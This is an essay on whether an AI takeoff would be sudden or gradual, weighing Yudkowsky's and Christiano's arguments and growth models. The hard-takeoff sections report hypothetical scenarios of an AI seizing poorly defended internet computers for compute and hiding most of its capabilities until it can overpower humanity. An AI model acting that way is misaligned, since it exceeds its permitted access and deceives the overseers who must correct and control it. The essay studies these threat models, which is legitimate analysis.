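# Whether a technological singularity would be a sudden break or a gradual transition

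## What a technological singularity is and what "sudden" can mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which machines drive progress so fast that human life cannot go on as before and people cannot predict what will come next. Most versions of the idea rest on a feedback loop, usually called an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems become good enough at research to improve AI systems and each generation speeds up work on the next. The takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A takeoff is fast (or hard) if it is short and comes with little warning, and slow (or soft) if people have time to see it coming and respond.

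People have argued for decades over whether a technological singularity would begin with a sudden break or grow out of gradual acceleration. They disagree partly about machines and partly about what the words mean. "Singularity" has meant an infinite rate of progress, a limit to prediction, and machines surpassing people. "Sudden" has at least five meanings, and a takeoff could be sudden in one sense but not the others.

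### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The idea that progress accelerates towards some limit predates the computer. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find it in the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 generalised the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration". Adams later extended the law to thought. He predicted that by 2025 at the latest the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity", which is as close as any of the early authors came to predicting an infinite rate.

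The word "singularity" comes from Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary in which Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it made in how people live. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The only record of the remark is this one sentence, in Ulam's wording, and it includes no date, mechanism or thinking machines. It doesn't clearly imply an infinite rate of progress either, because in mathematics an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function takes almost every value, while a curve that simply shoots up to infinity has a pole. Later writers have relied heavily on the remark, though one reported sentence can't support much interpretation.

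In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good gave no growth rate or duration for the explosion in this passage, but he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

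Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to intelligent machines in a column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. The column is the earliest use recorded in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. In it, Vinge compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. He used the word mainly for a limit to prediction, and complained that writers could no longer set a realistic story more than a century ahead unless a nuclear war intervened to hold progress back.

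Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) made superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He argued that once minds greater than human ones drive progress, they will create still greater minds, on a shorter time scale. He saw several ways such minds could arise (intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, biological improvement of the brain) and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Without superhuman intelligence, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb, and he thought von Neumann had still had ordinary progress in mind. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, kept in Elon University's collection of predictions, he still gave unpredictability as the reason for the name. Much of the imagery of suddenness also comes from him, including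 change "in the blink of an eye" and a trigger that might surprise even the researchers who set it off.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the idea of a singularity widely known, and his version is more gradual. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes a period of accelerating progress with no sudden jump. Growth rates "will still be finite" throughout, but so extreme that they appear to tear history in two, at least to people who have not merged with their technology. Kurzweil estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Measured at the rate of the year 2000, the whole twentieth century amounts to about twenty years of progress, and the twenty-first to roughly twenty thousand.

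### Acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence

In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the London think tank Sapience Project, Eden (2016) concluded that every careful account of the singularity combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Eden started from a reasonable doubt about whether the word refers to anything at all, given how many versions are in circulation (Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine).

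Acceleration is the easiest of these to measure. Kurzweil measured it in computation per dollar, Good in intelligence, and others in economic output. Superintelligence means minds so far beyond ours that an IQ score would no longer be informative. These minds could be machines or people greatly enhanced by technology, and Eden blames a lot of confusion on writers who mix up the two scenarios.

The word "discontinuity" is used in two senses. Eden uses it for a turning point in history, which he compares to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary from behind which no light reaches an outside observer. This sense concerns what people can foresee or understand and implies little about the shape of any curve, so Eden allows the turning point to last anywhere from a few hours to several decades. In arguments about takeoff, the word usually means a jump, which could not last for decades.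 A jump is a change in the level of some quantity, or in its growth rate, well beyond what the earlier trend predicted.

The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden treats as a powerful critic, accepts two of the three parts, acceleration and superintelligence, but rejects discontinuity. Chaisson argues that, on a cosmic scale, there is no reason to think the next step more important than the earlier appearances of complex systems. That may well be true, but it settles little for people who live through the step, because their timescale is a few decades.

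### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Acceleration can take different mathematical forms, and only some of them lead to a special date. The three quantities in this table all start at 1 and reach 2 after fifty years.

| Year *t* | Linear: adds 1 every 50 years | Exponential: doubles every 50 years | Hyperbolic: 100/(100 − *t*) | Years until the hyperbolic quantity next doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
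| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25 |
| 75 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 | 12.5 |
| 90 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 99 | 2.98 | 3.9 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 3 | 4 | no value | none |

The three would be hard to tell apart for the first fifty years. At year 25 they are at 1.5, 1.41 and 1.33, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. By year 99, one is more than twenty-five times as large as either of the others.

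Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth differ in how the rate of growth depends on the quantity's size. A linear quantity gains the same amount every year, dx/dt = c. An exponential one gains in proportion to its size, dx/dt = kx, so its percentage growth rate stays at k and its doubling time is constant. At 1% a year it doubles in about 70 years, and at 3% in about 23. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises in proportion to the size, dx/dt = kx². The solution is x = 1/(k(T − t)), where T is a fixed date, and the percentage growth rate is 1/(T − t). A hundred years before T, the quantity grows at 1% a year. Ten years before T it grows at 10%, and one year before at 100%.

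An exponential has no special point. Every value on the curve in the table doubles after fifty years, but the shape stays the same, so from any point on it the past looks nearly flat and the future nearly vertical. Kurzweil calls the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable the "knee of the curve", but where the knee appears on a chart depends on the vertical axis. Magnifying the axis tenfold moves it about 3.3 doublings earlier. The writer Kevin Kelly has argued with Kurzweil over what this implies for the singularity. The hyperbola fits infinitely many doublings in before year 100, because each doubling takes half of the time that remains, and 50 + 25 + 12.5 and so on adds up to exactly 100. Changing the scale does not move that date. Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky each reached a shrinking series of this kind by imagining computers that speed up their own development.

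The computer scientist Ed Felten, a singularity sceptic, doubts that anything real grows this way. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of CITP, a Princeton research centre, he points out that a literal singularity needs doubling times that shrink all the way to zero, which faster-than-exponential growth does not guarantee. In Kurzweil's "double" exponential, for example, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so the curve eventually exceeds every ordinary exponential but is still finite on every date. Felten knows of no theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity, and adds that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially over time.

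Paul Christiano, whose arguments for a continuous takeoff are among the best known, objected to that last claim in the comments. He wrote that almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially over the long run. Population, for example, once grew at 0.001% a year, later at 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. If those figures are even roughly right, Felten's generalisation is too strong. But Christiano also granted that output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, and that growth rates cannot rise for ever because resources will run out. He thought the open question was whether growth could still reach 10% or 100% a year, which most people would count as a singularity even though growth would remain finite.

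It seems sensible to read T as the date by which the hyperbola must have stopped describing the world, because no physical quantity reaches infinity. A good fit to past data would show that growth rates had been rising with size, but not how far they could rise before something stopped them.

### Five meanings of "sudden"

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay from the LessWrong forum, separates two claims that are often confused: that AI progress will be discontinuous, and that it will be fast. Discontinuous progress requires a switch to a new growth mode, which appears as a jump in AI's capabilities or in their rate of change. Fast progress can occur within a single growth mode if it is hyperbolic or similarly steep. World output over the past 10,000 years fits one hyperbolic trend, even though the industrial revolution looks sudden on a scale of millennia. The essay calls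 such a trend continuous but fast.

"Sudden" can refer to a jump in level, a jump in growth rate, or a short duration. It can also mean a lack of warning, as with Vinge's surprised researchers, or a loss of human understanding, as with Eden's event horizon. Each of these can occur without the others.

Powered flight is a good example of a jump in level. Within a short time, people went from having no heavier-than-air flying machines to having one that worked. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* attributes this jump to two things. Very few people were working on the problem, so the Wright brothers could make several of the necessary breakthroughs in a row, and there isn't much between a glider and an aeroplane. A jump in level needn't change the growth rate. Some measure of AI ability could leap from 100 to 150 overnight and then keep growing at its old 5% a year. A jump needn't be a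 surprise either. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single night in 1967, after four years of preparation.

A jump in growth rate is harder to spot when it happens. Suppose an economy that grows at 3.5% a year switches one day to 35%. A week later, output is only about half a percent above the old trend, well within the error of any statistic, and people might need months to be sure anything had changed. After ten years, output is about fourteen times what it would have been on the old trend.

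A takeoff can be short without either kind of jump. The hyperbola in the table takes fifty years to go from 1 to 2, but near the end of the century it goes from 1,000 to 10,000 in about 33 days of calendar time, with no break in the curve. A continuous takeoff could therefore be over before a parliament had finished debating it. Christiano expects a more gradual one, in which AI that brings perhaps 50% annual economic growth arrives years before AI that brings 100%. The length of that gap is his forecast and not part of the definition of continuous takeoff.

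Whether a change comes without warning depends on the observer as much as on the growth curve. Kurzweil tells a parable about the owner of a lake whose lily pads double in number every few days. For months they cover only tiny patches. With less than 1% of the water covered, the owner goes on holiday for a few weeks, and returns to find the lake full of lily pads and the fish dead. Seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, were enough to cover the lake. The growth was exponential throughout, with a constant doubling time, so the owner could have predicted this if he had tracked the doubling time instead of the area covered.

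A subject can outgrow human understanding gradually. In the obituary that introduced the word "singularity", Ulam mentions von Neumann's regret that no single brain could any longer have more than a passing knowledge of more than a third of pure mathematics. The subject had become too large one paper at a time. The atomic bomb is the opposite case, because it was a large jump in destructive power, but its makers understood the physics well enough to calculate the jump beforehand.

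Evidence for one kind of suddenness is weak evidence for another. Even if technologies usually improve smoothly, people may not have time to react to the next one. A model in which the whole takeoff happens within a year doesn't show that it will begin with a jump. A gradual transition can also come earlier than a sudden one. If AI already speeds up research somewhat before it reaches human level, then, other things being equal, it gets there sooner than if the speedup began only at human level.

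### Three expectations

Those who expect a sudden break think that AI must cross some threshold before it can keep improving itself, and that growth switches to a much faster mode once it does. Yudkowsky made the classic statement of this view in 2008, but *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes him as saying that he was not predicting an equation that literally reaches infinity in finite time. Others, including Christiano, expect continuous acceleration, in which AI that speeds up research a little arrives before AI that speeds it up a lot. In their view, human progress continues but shrinks relative to that of machines. A third group thinks bottlenecks will prevent both outcomes, because some steps stay slow however fast everything else becomes.

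"Inverse growth" describes growth in inverse proportion to the time remaining before a date T, following the hyperbola 1/(T − t). The literature calls this hyperbolic growth. The phrase is not a name for the continuous view or any other school, and it does not mean that human progress runs backwards. The claim that the human share of progress is falling is separate and does not require hyperbolic growth. If human output doubles every twenty years and machine output every two, both grow exponentially, and the human share still approaches zero.

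## The case for a sudden break

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the best-known advocate of a sudden break, expects AI to improve itself faster than anyone can follow once it passes a threshold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the idea as a formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and judged a takeoff of days, months or a few years more likely than one of decades.

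*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares AI progress to simple and compound interest. Improving an AI doesn't make its human developers any smarter, so their progress resembles simple interest. When an AI improves its own algorithms, the gains compound because each one helps it find the next. Yudkowsky argues that a chain of such feedbacks should either die out quickly or produce runaway growth. Growth at a pace comfortable for humans would require diminishing returns that offset the feedback almost exactly, a narrow possibility he calls the "soft takeoff keyhole".

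One reader objected in the comments that the growth constant in a compound-interest equation can take any value, and that no particular value separates slow from fast. Another asked how Yudkowsky could allow a takeoff of an hour or a day but rule out one of six months, when he admitted that nobody could calculate its path. Yudkowsky answered that people can estimate the size of a target without knowing where a projectile will land. He argued that human timescales cover a small part of the range of possible speeds, so an AI will probably be either too slow to matter or too fast for people to follow.

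This answer is fair if the speed of AI progress could be anything. But people will do the early work on any AI, as the second objector also said, so progress will start at human speed. The case for a sudden break therefore needs a mechanism that quickly makes progress much faster, and Yudkowsky offers several.

### The last gear

Yudkowsky suggests that general intelligence may be like "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". An AI might have perception, memory and concepts but still achieve little until its designers add something like the ability to reflect on its own thinking.

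The threshold he feels most able to predict is when an AI understands AI theory. The AI would have to be able to rewrite a standard textbook of the field, not just edit its own code, because otherwise people still supply the ideas and the AI only refines the details.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that the process might start earlier than that. Natural selection produced human intelligence with no understanding, by trying roughly 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. Computer scientists understand far more but try far fewer designs. An AI somewhere between the two might succeed where both have so far failed, because it could use each improvement to search for the next. Evolution never did this, since the intelligence of *Homo erectus* played no part in choosing later mutations. Yudkowsky's median guess puts the threshold well above an improved optimising compiler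 (a program that makes other programs run faster) and well below an AI with von Neumann's talent, running fast and in many copies. This range is very wide, which he says mostly reflects ignorance.

### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky's best-known analogy is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in a rackets court in Chicago in 1942. The reaction's growth depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod six inches at a time, and after each step the neutron level rose and then settled. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes and had risen 16,000-fold when the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

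The pile had a k of only 1.0006, and its reaction grew slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. Without these, k would have been 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same fourteen doublings would have taken less than a second and a half.

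In an AI, k would measure how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky distinguishes three cases. If k is below 1, the result is a fizzle. Suppose an AI's gains are only the logarithm of the work it puts in. A thousand units of work then yield 6.908 units of improvement, and reinvesting those raises the yield only to 6.915. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, a view he attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, whom he debated at length in 2008. If k is well above 1 and the improvements take effect quickly, the result is an intelligence explosion.

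Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this threshold in a published exchange. Christiano had written that an AI mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that behaviour differs hugely between a k of 0.999 and a k of 1.001. The arithmetic supports him, since after ten thousand generations a million neutrons become about 45 at 0.999 and about 22 billion at 1.001.

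By the same arithmetic, a threshold needn't come as a surprise. Below it, a pile multiplies the neutrons from an outside source by 1/(1 − k), which is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If human researchers are the outside source, an AI with a k of 0.9 already makes their work go ten times as far, although it could not keep improving without them. People would have plenty of notice if k rose slowly through these values. The chain reaction gives a sudden break only if k passes quickly through the values just below 1, or skips them. Yudkowsky expects k to rise quickly, with the mediocre self-improver arriving perhaps a month before the great one, and possibly an hour before.

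Yudkowsky warns in the 2013 paper against reading too much into the comparison, because an AI would look for ways around an obstacle, whereas uranium does nothing about a control rod. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander objects that discoveries, unlike neutrons, aren't lost, so any AI that can keep improving itself is in some sense already critical. He imagines Elon Musk replacing his brain with an editable computer of the same ability and becoming immortal. Musk would presumably become superintelligent eventually, but his first breakthrough might take a year, as it would for any other clever person. How suddenly he gets there depends on whether the second takes longer, because the easy discoveries are gone, or less time, because he is now slightly cleverer. This seems a better way to put the question, and k alone doesn't answer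 it.

### Spare computing power and instant copies

An AI might also speed up because it suddenly gains more computing power. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky describes a system on a thousand processors that needs fifty years to carry out its planned improvements. It then takes over badly defended computers across the internet, or legally rents more. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power makes it only ten times as fast, the work takes five years instead of fifty. Every later improvement also runs on 10,000 times as much hardware, so it has a larger effect than it would have had before. This could push a system past the critical point.

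Yudkowsky thinks hardware is far more advanced than our knowledge of how to think with it, and he calls this kind of unused capacity an overhang. A neuron fires about a hundred times a second, while processors in 2008 ran through two billion cycles a second. If people had talked without a pause for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made about 10¹² remarks. He later estimated that a single processor from 2013 performs a hundred times that many sequential steps in a day. Somebody who found the right algorithm could therefore run serious thought on existing machines, and Yudkowsky expects an abrupt change when that happens.

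Software also spreads faster than anything biological. In the human lineage, brains grew about fivefold in five million years, and Yudkowsky contrasts this with a successful AI that expands onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He ranks having more minds as the smallest advantage, having bigger or faster minds above it, and having better-designed minds highest, since no number of chimpanzees could do a physicist's work. He therefore thinks Hanson's forecasts, which rest on copies of human minds, are too low.

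An AI that can choose among these routes will prefer the quick ones. An investment that grows by 0.1% an hour, with gains reinvested, returns more than 6,000-fold in a year, so it beats one that returns a hundredfold over the same period. Software changes can take hours, while a new chip factory takes years. Yudkowsky's argument therefore does not require Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to continue.

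### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom put these mechanisms into one expression, in which the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the optimisation power applied to it divided by its recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort. The "crossover" comes when the system begins to supply most of it.

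In a simple case, people supply one unit of power a year against a recalcitrance of 10, so the system gains 0.1 units of ability a year. When its ability reaches 1, it takes over the work and supplies power equal to its ability. Its growth from then on depends on recalcitrance.

| Recalcitrance as ability *I* grows | Rate of improvement | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in step: 10 × *I* | 0.1 | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
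| Stays at 10 | *I*/10 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| Falls in step: 10/*I* | *I*²/10 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |

The feedback gives linear, exponential or hyperbolic growth, and on the falling path the formula becomes infinite after ten years. None of the three growth patterns contains a jump, since on the day the AI takes over, it improves at 0.1 units a year, the same rate as before.

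A sudden jump would come from overhangs. Bostrom thought that computers able to run many fast copies might already exist when the software arrived, and that the system could also absorb the contents of the internet. If hardware increased a thousandfold overnight and power rose with it, a constant recalcitrance of 10 would mean a doubling time of two and a half days instead of 6.9 years. On Yudkowsky's more cautious assumption, that 10,000 times the hardware brings ten times the speed, the doubling time would be about eight months. Both count as fast, but only the longer one would leave people time to discuss what was happening.

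The evidence on recalcitrance is mixed. Exponential progress in computer chips suggests that recalcitrance falls as technology improves, but *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* offers another explanation. The industry's effort was also growing exponentially, and in a range of industries production doubled faster than costs halved. In many other kinds of work, returns diminish as effort accumulates. Critics such as the philosopher David Thorstad doubt that recalcitrance would stay low for long, and the formula can't resolve the disagreement because it can equally describe progress that fizzles out.

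### From chimpanzees to people

Yudkowsky most often cites human evolution as evidence. By his figure, chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA, and their brains have much the same anatomy at a quarter of the size, yet only people have built nuclear reactors and gone to the Moon. Human brains evolved to chip handaxes and outwit other people, but they can also do physics. He concludes that a modest change in design can produce many abilities at once, including ones that nothing had selected for.

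He also looks for signs of diminishing returns and finds none. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had brought little benefit, any gain in the brain's efficiency should have led to a smaller brain that used less energy. But brains grew, much as people may spend more on lighting when each lamp becomes cheaper to run.

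*Hard Takeoff* claims only that this history "lightly suggests" a threshold. Chimpanzees and people have evolved separately for long enough that the difference between them could come from a long series of improvements. Yudkowsky also grants that people far outnumber chimpanzees and share what they know. Part of the human advantage may therefore be a one-time gain from language, which an AI could not repeat. He is willing to believe that people have crossed thresholds of this kind, but not that a species as young as ours has already crossed them all.

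Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to produce technology. Chimpanzees did not survive by doing science or accumulating a culture, so a simple change that would have made them much better at these things could go unused for millions of years. AI developers want useful systems and will make such a change as soon as they find it. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but a company that cared about profit would never have gone without one.

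Yudkowsky conceded that the curve should look at least somewhat different if people select for generality directly. But he thought Christiano had shown only that AI might develop smoothly, and had then treated smoothness as the default. Humans are an existing design with very wide abilities, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why AI must first pass through a form that is nearly as general but a tenth as powerful.

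Christiano has the stronger argument about probability. A single case, produced by a process that was optimizing for other things, shows that a leap is possible but is weak evidence of how likely one is when thousands of engineers are looking for every intermediate step. Alexander also came to think that the analogy deserves little weight. It could be more useful for estimating how long a leap would take. He notes that seven million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals appeared, correspond to about one year of the history of AI, though he calls the comparison very forced.

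### Half-built engines

Yudkowsky argues that people are generally wrong to expect 95% of a technology to bring a large part of its benefits. He points out that a year before Bitcoin, nobody ran a cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, broke the trend in how well computers played Go, although he says it added little to existing AI techniques.

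In the discussion that followed the 2021 exchange, one commenter compared Yudkowsky's picture of AI to a steam locomotive. Without its pistons, it moves only as fast as people can push it, perhaps 1 km/h. With them, it accelerates to 100 km/h. It passes through 20 km/h on the way, but there is never a period when locomotives travel at that speed and people get used to it.

A reply on Christiano's side drew on the history of steam engines. Thomas Savery's and Thomas Newcomen's early engines were weak and wasted most of their fuel, but they pumped water, which was worth paying for. Generations of improvement passed before an engine could pull its own weight along a track. Inventors sell early but complete machines like Newcomen's, rather than advanced ones with parts missing, like a locomotive without pistons.

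Yudkowsky's side can fairly reply that the first version of anything is poor compared with later versions, but its effect on the world depends on what it is. The atomic bombs of 1945 were crude by later standards and still destroyed cities. We can't tell from either history whether the first AI system that can carry on research alone will be more like Newcomen's pump or the first bomb. Christiano adds that Go had attracted little investment before AlphaGo, which left room for a leap, whereas he expects the systems that matter most to come out of an industry that has already spent trillions.

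### Which kinds of suddenness the case needs

Yudkowsky's argument requires a jump in what AI can do in the world, or in how fast it improves, with too little warning for an effective response. It doesn't require every curve to break. Alexander gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. A minor journal prints a paper about it in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society is transformed in the year it goes from 66 to 200, though the rate of growth is the same. Yudkowsky fully expects that somebody looking back could find smooth trends underneath, but he doubts that anybody could say beforehand which point on them matters.

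Christiano responded by asking for a measure of impact that Yudkowsky does care about, such as money earned or jobs done, and offered to predict gradual change in it. Yudkowsky expects those measures to stay on trend too, until the end. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road, and designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time when approval takes months. An AI could also hide its strength, and one that could conceal 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to wait until it could conceal everything. In this scenario, the economy grows at its usual few per cent a year until everyone dies. The view is coherent, but it leaves little evidence that could count against it before the catastrophe. Alexander observes that until then, such a world would look the same as one that keeps growing steadily.

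The case does not depend on a particular duration either. Yudkowsky allowed that sustained self-improvement could take anywhere from seconds to years to produce superintelligence. Nate Soares, who also works at the institute, describes another possible break, a "sharp left turn" in which an AI's abilities quickly extend to many new fields. This could happen without the AI rewriting itself.

The danger is a separate question from whether progress is sudden, because gradual progress can also take AI past the point where it could overpower humanity. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares stress the difference between the time before that point and the time after, because control methods tested before it must work on the first attempt after it.

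### Whether recent AI fits the view

By 2021 Yudkowsky thought events had gone further in his direction than he had predicted. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, surprised many people with the range of things it could do. He called its generality wide but shallow because it came from memorising patterns in vast amounts of text, and he did not think it had the deeper kind that people have. Language models therefore don't disprove his view, since the last gear could still be missing. But they have been useful in many fields without it, which fits the early pumps better than the broken locomotive.

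Protein folding complicates both sides' arguments. In 2013 Yudkowsky gave predicting protein structures as an example of what an AI might do once an intelligence explosion was well under way. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later did this so much better than expected that, by his account, it shocked the field, which supports his view that progress can be sudden. But AlphaFold 2 was a specialised program that did not improve itself, so its success did not involve an intelligence explosion.

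Christiano and Yudkowsky's clearest disagreement about the near future was over coding assistants. Christiano forecast bad ones, then slightly better ones, and expected a large effect on programming speed well before any takeoff. Yudkowsky thought Codex, OpenAI's 2021 coding system, was surprisingly capable when it appeared, and he expected further jumps. Coding assistants have since become useful in stages, much as Christiano forecast, though Yudkowsky had never denied that useful systems would come before a takeoff.

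A few months after the exchange, the two did agree on a bet about how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky gave the early date somewhat higher odds than Christiano did. In July 2025 both Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported gold-medal scores, so AI got good at competition mathematics sooner than Christiano had thought likely. This is evidence about the speed of progress, but only weak evidence about whether there is a threshold, because a fast continuous trend would have produced the same scores.

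## The case for a continuous acceleration

In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) argues for gradual change because he expects weaker AI to transform the world before anyone builds a superintelligent machine. He accepts that such a machine would transform the world very quickly, but he expects that by the time it arrives, growth will already be far above its usual rate and most people will have noticed that something strange is going on. As he understands them, people who expect a sudden break picture a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody is about to gain a decisive advantage.

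### The slightly worse version

Building a slightly worse version of something is easier than building the thing itself, so somebody will normally do it earlier. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would have almost as large an effect, with growth nearly as fast and military advantages nearly as great. If both claims hold, AI's effects on the world must pass through intermediate levels before reaching the most extreme ones. Christiano thinks this pattern has held up very well in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He says he would be largely persuaded that AI will jump if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as the arguments for a jump in explosive power.

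The pursuit of profit should keep each advance in AI small. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, spending half as much on a weaker AI that could transform the economy would almost certainly have been worthwhile, because its owner would have had six months of enormous profits. Somebody should therefore have built that AI already, and the same reasoning applies to the version before it.

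This argument requires investors to see the opportunity, and Christiano expects that they will. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent about $100 billion a year on hardware research and $10 billion on AI research, and he expected the total to reach trillions before a takeoff. He imagined Google spending hundreds of billions on automating AI research, and chipmakers' suppliers raising prices as everybody tried to expand at once. Yudkowsky answered that this scenario was more or less impossible under his model. Company accounts could settle the disagreement well before any takeoff.

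Yudkowsky mainly objects to the claim about effects, because he thinks an AI with most of the necessary parts may still achieve very little. In one version of this worry, early AI has a limitation that shrinks until, one day, it disappears and the AI becomes universal, meaning that it can learn anything given enough time. Christiano replies that designers want useful systems, so if universality is so valuable, they will accept slower and more expensive systems to get it early. He therefore expects the first universal AI to be slow, expensive and not very good.

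Yudkowsky called the argument that universal AI would start out weak "very plausibly true" but insufficient, because a weak universal AI might still become a powerful one within months if its owners gave it a hundred times as much computing power. He is right that the argument leaves open how fast universal AI would improve from that starting point.

Christiano makes the same argument about deployment. Today's AI takes a long time to put to use and very powerful AI will take little, so he expects there to be systems in between that take an intermediate time. He also doubts that output will jump when the last people are removed from a process, because by then they will be making modest improvements to it rather than holding it back. Yudkowsky thought this poorly described how cars stopped needing horses, or how computers came to play Go without people.

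### Four years before one

Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He adds that an eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year one. Doubling in *n* years requires average annual growth of 2^(1/*n*) − 1.

| World output doubles in | Average annual growth |
|---|---|
| 25 years, roughly the recent pace | 2.8% |
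| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The four-year doubling would require growth nearly seven times as fast as the recent pace, and the one-year doubling about 36 times as fast. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Hyperbolic growth passes the test because it completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins. On the curve 1/(T − t), each doubling takes half of the time that remains before T, so the four-year doubling runs from eight to four years before T, and the first one-year doubling starts two years before T. But a smooth curve can fail the test if each doubling takes less than a quarter as long as the one before, because the first one-year doubling then starts before a four-year doubling is complete.

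The test also guarantees less warning than it seems to. Three years of ordinary 3% growth followed by one year of 83% growth would double output in four years, and the one-year doubling could start immediately afterwards. The test is best read as a rough measure of how much the economy changes before the fastest growth begins, since it can't distinguish a smooth curve from a jump.

### The pace of the handover

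Christiano's more important argument is that when AI takes over the work of improving AI, it will be improving at about the same pace as human researchers managed just before. AI's contribution to research starts near zero and grows, so it overtakes the human contribution when the two are equal. If an AI working alone could double its abilities in ten seconds, it should earlier have needed a month, and before that a year. At the one-year pace it was already keeping up with people, so it would have taken over then. Christiano makes the same argument about culture, which he thinks overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast.

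One reader of the debate proposed a simple equation that illustrates this. Let *a* be the quality of AI, *h* the rate at which people improve it and *ra* the rate at which AI improves itself:

da/dt = h + ra

Early on, *h* is much larger than *ra*, and quality rises almost in a straight line. Later, *ra* is much larger, and quality grows exponentially. The transition comes when *ra* equals *h* and quality is rising at 2*h*, twice as fast as people could manage alone. Growth is continuous throughout, although approximating the curve by a straight line followed by an exponential would make the change between the two phases look sharp.

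Christiano agreed that this was the right kind of model. But he expects growth to change from exponential to hyperbolic, and thought the equation ended in exponential growth only because of how it represents technology. While people do the work alone, he expects the efficiency of AI to double about once a year, depending on investment. Once AI does most of the work, he expects a doubling perhaps every six months. After that, the doublings should follow a roughly hyperbolic path.

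How long the last stage takes depends on how quickly the doublings shorten, which in turn depends on the returns to research. If the first doubling after the handover takes six months, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, take between one and five years in these examples:

| Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings | Limit for all later doublings |
|---|---|---|
| As long as the one before | 5 years | none |
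| 90% as long | 3.3 years | 5 years |
| 80% as long | 2.2 years | 2.5 years |
| Half as long | just under 1 year | 1 year |

In a long discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky doubted that "roughly as fast as the humans" meant anything definite, and asked what the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress would measure. Christiano suggested how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how much results improve when spending stays the same. Yudkowsky agreed that the first would be interesting to measure but wasn't sure it would be relevant to anything important.

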